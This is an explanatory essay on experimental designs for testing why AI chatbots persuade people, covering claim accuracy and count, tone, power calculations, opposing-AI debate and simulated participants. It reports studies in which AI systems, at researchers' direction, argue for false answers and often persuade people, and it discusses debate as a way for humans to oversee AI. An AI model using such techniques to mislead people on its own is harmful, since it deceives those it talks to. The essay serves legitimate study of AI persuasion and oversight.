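An experiment could test whether an AI's persuasiveness depends on the accuracy of its claims or only on their number. The AI would argue for one position, such as that a town should build a tram, in four versions, with either five or twenty claims that are either all accurate or all false. Researchers would check the claims in advance and keep the tone and total length the same. The table shows hypothetical persuasive effects in percentage points.

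| | Five claims | Twenty claims | Gain from more claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Accurate claims | 5.5 | 10.0 | 4.5 |

Extra claims help in both rows here, but they help 1.5 points more when they are accurate. Statisticians call this difference between the two gains an interaction. The factual-style explanation predicts such an interaction and an overall lead for accurate claims. If volume alone persuades, the two gains should be equal and the rows should match. If the AI persuades through superhuman skill, it should do about as well with false claims as with accurate ones, and it should need few of either.

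Writing the false claims is difficult. If researchers make them as plausible as the accurate ones, they remove a difference that might make accurate claims more persuasive. But if a model invents whatever sounds best, the experiment partly measures how well it invents. A reasonable compromise is to use false claims as a model would normally produce them, have a separate group of people rate how plausible every claim looks, and report results with and without adjusting for those ratings.

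Jones and colleagues have run an experiment with some of these features. They assigned an AI to argue for the true or the false answer to questions about subjects such as physics and probability. On questions where participants were unsure, the AI persuaded them 76% of the time with a true answer and 82% with a false one, a difference that chance could explain. In the first conversation, which was about a question the participant had answered with high confidence, an AI that disagreed succeeded 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, in two experiments combined. A repeat of the tram experiment should therefore measure participants' confidence beforehand.

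They did not vary the number of claims, but a third experiment included a message that gave an answer without any reasons. After that message, 17% of participants gave up a correct answer they had been very confident in, compared with 42% after a conversation. Each participant should also have only one conversation. Liu and colleagues had a model argue for right or wrong answers to a series of quiz questions, and it became less persuasive as the quiz went on. People who had resisted its arguments for wrong answers also complied less afterwards.

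### How many people it takes

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. A difference of 3 points is a sensible target, because that is roughly what a conversation added to a single message in the 2025 political experiments. Assume that people's final ratings still differ with a standard deviation of 15 points after accounting for where they started. For a comparison of two groups,

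people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × spread² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% two-sided test, which counts a result as significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With a spread of 15 and a difference of 3,

2 × 7.84 × 225 ÷ 9 = 392 people per group

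The interaction in the tram experiment takes far more:

people per cell = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × spread² ÷ interaction²

4 × 7.84 × 225 ÷ 2.25 = 3,136 people per cell

With four cells, the experiment needs 12,544 people, or 3,136 per cell. Each cell has to be eight times as large as a group in the simple comparison, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed and comparing four uncertain averages instead of two doubles it. If the assumed spread is 20 points, the simple comparison needs about 697 people per group and the four-cell experiment needs about 5,575 per cell.

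Conversations with the same human persuader are not fully independent, so an experiment with human persuaders would need more of them. But Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2026 that the persuasiveness of people in the same class of persuaders varied with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 4% more conversations if each debater held 20.

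A study with 50 people per group would have a standard error of 3 points. If the true difference were 3 points, the study would miss it about five times in six, so a null result would be weak evidence that no difference exists. A significant result would exaggerate the difference, because an estimate would have to be at least nearly 6 points, twice the true value, to reach significance.

Among the unsure participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, confidence moved 7.7 points less towards true answers than towards false ones. But the reported statistics imply an interval from about 20 points less to 5 points more, which includes the 3.1-point truth advantage that researchers estimated for conspiracy theories.

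In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had a model rate each message's appeals to logic, emotion and authority in conversations with 32 people. Heavier use of authority was associated with 9.7 points less persuasion, which was just statistically significant. Heavier use of logic was associated with 9.1 points less, which was not. These similar estimates don't show that one matters and the other doesn't. To support a claim that two persuaders are equally effective, an experiment needs a confidence interval that excludes any difference large enough to matter. An interval of plus or minus 1.5 points would require about 770 people per group.

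### Length, delay and claims apart

Researchers could repeat the throughput test but make its three changes independently. The AI's messages would be 100 or 200 words long, arrive immediately or after a minute, and contain two or five fact-checkable claims, which gives eight versions. The issue, model, tone and number of turns would stay the same.

If volume persuades, only the number of claims should matter. Under the factual-style explanation, the number of claims should also matter, but longer messages could help when the extra words explain why a fact is relevant. A persuader with superhuman skill should be almost as persuasive with fewer facts, because it can use the space for other techniques. Delay isn't important in either explanation, so a large effect of waiting would mean that boredom or lost momentum accounted for part of the AI's defeat in the original test.

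Each of the eight versions can have a fairly small group because every participant contributes to all three comparisons. Half of them get long messages and half get short ones, and the same is true of delay and claims. With 98 people per version, or 784 in total, each comparison has 392 people on either side. That is enough only to estimate the average effect of each feature. Testing whether, say, claims matter more in long messages would again take thousands of participants.

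The long message with few claims is awkward to write because something has to fill the remaining words. Empty padding would make length look harmful, while reasons and examples would add arguments that the claim count misses. Costello and colleagues give a similar warning about their fact-free and concise chatbots, which differ in kind, so comparing them can't show the smallest number of facts that still works.

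Existing comparisons of length and content are mostly correlational. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of claims and the number of words into one equation and found that the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion. Liu and colleagues found that their model's messages were longer and more complex than people's, but complexity did not fully explain the model's advantage. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied length directly by limiting how much a model could write. Longer texts were generally more persuasive, but the study tested them on other AI models rather than people.

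### One case in several tones

To test the effect of tone, researchers could write the same claims in neutral, fervent and warm wording. Each wording would have a one-sided form and a balanced form that adds the two best points for the other side. The one-sided texts would include background information as long as those two points, so that both forms are the same length. In a seventh version, the AI would be free to adapt its tone to the listener.

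If chatbots persuade through their factual style, fervent wording should do worst, and balance should do little harm or even help. If they persuade through the volume of their claims, tone should make no difference, and balance should weaken the case by adding claims against it. The superhuman-skill explanation doesn't firmly predict how any one tone will do, but the AI that can choose its tone should persuade more people than any version that can't.

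It is hard to change a text's wording without changing its content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays revised by people and by models. People's edits typically changed the amount of emotional language by less than 5%, while the models added more of it and tended to make critical passages more positive. So if a model rewrites only the warm and fervent texts, they will differ from the neutral one in unintended ways. Experimenters should put all three through the same rewriting process, then check that each version still contains every claim.

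Researchers should also confirm that participants perceive the tones as different. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports an experiment in which models reworded arguments to make them more emotional and human readers looked for fallacies. Readers' ratings of how emotional an argument was had a correlation of only 0.20 with one another. With agreement that weak, many participants may not find a text fervent even if researchers do, and finding no difference in persuasion between tones would mean little. The experiment also did not measure whether readers changed their opinions.

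Moore and colleagues reanalyzed 750 debates from the earlier GPT-4 debating experiment, and appeals to authority were again associated with less persuasion. This is only a hint that the wording matters, because nobody assigned the appeals at random, and persuaders may have turned to authority when they were already losing.

### False positions with a second source

In most persuasion experiments, people hear one side and have no chance to check it, which may overstate how persuasive someone who is wrong would be in ordinary life. A more realistic experiment would have an AI argue for a true or a false position to three groups. One group would hear only the AI, another could also search the web for five minutes, and the third would also hear an equally capable AI argue the opposite. The researchers would keep the persuader's instructions and the total time the same for all three groups.

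If chatbots persuade through factual style, letting people search or hear the other side should make them much less persuasive for false positions than for true ones. If they persuade through superhuman skill, they should keep most of their effect even when they are wrong and the listener can check. If they persuade through the number of claims they make, two AIs making equal numbers of claims should roughly cancel out, whichever is right.

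Learning the truth afterwards seems to protect people. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI argued for the wrong answer in each of five conversations. In the fifth, it persuaded 21% of participants who had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation and 48% of those who had not. But the participants who saw the answers learned them for certain and without effort, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up.

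A web search is less reliable because the results may include an AI-written summary, and *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) indicates that such summaries can change opinions. The researchers should also compare everyone who was *allowed* to search with everyone who was not, because people who choose to search are probably more skeptical to begin with.

Several experiments have already tested opposing AIs, though for another purpose. Some AI safety researchers hope that people can supervise systems that know more than they do by having two such systems debate. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, a human judge should be able to pick the right answer. These researchers usually compare two debating AIs with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong.

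In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debates between AIs gave judges no advantage, partly because the AIs were poor at quoting useful evidence. Newer models have done better. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. GPT-4o, which had access to sources, argued one or both sides, and the judges could ask questions. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate obscure scientific and technological subjects, such as "mirror life". The table gives the share of judges' answers that were correct.

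| Study | Two opposing AIs | One AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | 78% afterwards | 80% afterwards |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.3% before, 48.8% after |

The two recent results suggest that truth has an advantage when someone contests the falsehood. They are also some evidence that volume isn't the whole explanation, at least in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where both debaters had the same word limit. But the advantage was modest, and at least three in ten answers were still wrong after the debates.

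The result from Carro and colleagues is also less certain than it looks in the table. Their debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may only reflect unlucky guesses at the start. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, which is too few to rule out chance as the reason for the gap between the final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8%.

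In the single-adviser sessions run by Rahman and colleagues, the judge switched 75% of the time when the adviser was right and the judge was wrong. When the adviser was wrong and the judge was right, the judge still switched 51% of the time. True arguments therefore persuaded more often even without an opponent, although this may be because people who start out right hold their view more firmly.

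The true side might also win a debate because its advocate argues better. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more convincing when they defended their own answers, though the judge was also an AI. An experimenter could reduce this problem by giving both AIs claims from a pool prepared in advance. The opponent also has to keep objecting, because one that politely concedes could help the false side more than having no opponent would. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) studied how people conform when an AI gives way, using 480 Japanese crowdworkers in conversations where a second AI could raise objections to the persuader.

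### Persuading people of falsehoods

Two of the five designs require researchers to mislead people deliberately. In the tram experiment, half of the 12,544 participants would hear only false claims. Deceiving people about a fictional town's tram is easier to justify than deceiving them about a vaccine, and using a subject nobody will act on weakens the test only slightly.

Participants can agree to deception in general without knowing where it will occur. Jones and colleagues explained in their consent form that some deception was necessary and that they would reveal everything at the end. Participants then received a list of every question they had answered, with the correct answers. Such a warning may make people more suspicious and reduce all the effects, but every group reads the same form, so comparing the groups is still fair.

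Debriefing does not reach people who leave early. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants who were matched with a partner had no final rating. At that rate, about 220 to 310 people would leave the tram experiment having heard only false claims. Researchers can send a correction to everyone who started, but they can't make people read it. They should also measure belief after the correction, as the conspiracy researchers did, to check whether it worked.

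Beliefs based on good evidence might last longer than beliefs based on invented evidence, but a same-day test couldn't detect that difference. Correcting participants immediately makes it almost impossible to study, because researchers would have to leave people misinformed for weeks.

Releasing the data can also cause harm. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts. The others often contain personal details, and a record of which conversations changed people's minds could help someone train a more persuasive model. Small studies can be unethical too, since misleading 100 people in an experiment too small to answer its question exposes them to falsehoods without producing useful evidence.

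### Simulated participants

Replacing people with language models would avoid these problems and make very large samples cheap. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) defends the practice on both grounds. Its experiments used models as the skeptics, ran more than 135,000 trials for each persuading model, and exposed no people to propaganda.

Models imitating people don't change position as people do. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 British adults read Reddit comments on three topics, then had six models imitate each person. The models changed position more often than the people did, but by less. They took neutral positions too often and could not predict which comments people would find convincing. They also could not predict people's starting opinions, and came close to people's final opinions on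 average only when the researchers supplied the starting ones.

Even then, the models missed a person's final answer by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 steps on a five-point scale, depending on the model. Errors in opposite directions largely canceled out, so each model's average was only 0.01 to 0.12 steps from the people's average. The largest of these gaps equals about 3 points on a 0–100 scale, which is as large as the effect that the sample size is calculated to detect. Because the errors varied with the topic and the comments, they could differ between groups and distort a comparison.

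*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models standing in for people can reveal an effect and its direction, but may get its size wrong, along with any differences between groups. The tram experiment tests for an interaction, which is a difference in the size of an effect, so it depends on what the models estimate least reliably. An experiment on tone would be biased towards the factual-style explanation, because models respond less than people to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility, according to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026).

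In the debate studies, the choice of simulated judge could reverse the conclusion. In Carro and colleagues' study, hearing two AIs argue raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the fall. Rahman and colleagues gave models the backgrounds and beliefs of different kinds of people, and after a debate these models judged correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for humans. Higher accuracy is useful when a model supervises other AIs, but a model used in place of human participants would understate how often people fall for false arguments.

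Better simulations may be possible. Moore and colleagues built one that tracks several related beliefs and updates them after each message. It scored 81 out of 100 for resembling a human, compared with 80 for transcripts of real people and 65 for an ordinary model. But another language model gave those scores. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models can't stand in for people in situations too far from their training data, and a new persuasion technique might well be such a situation.

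Simulated participants are more useful for preparing an experiment than for replacing it. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), models answer draft survey questions as different kinds of people, and researchers read the models' reasoning to see whether a question means the same thing to each group. In the tram experiment, this could reveal a confusing claim or an ambiguous rating scale before 12,544 people saw it.
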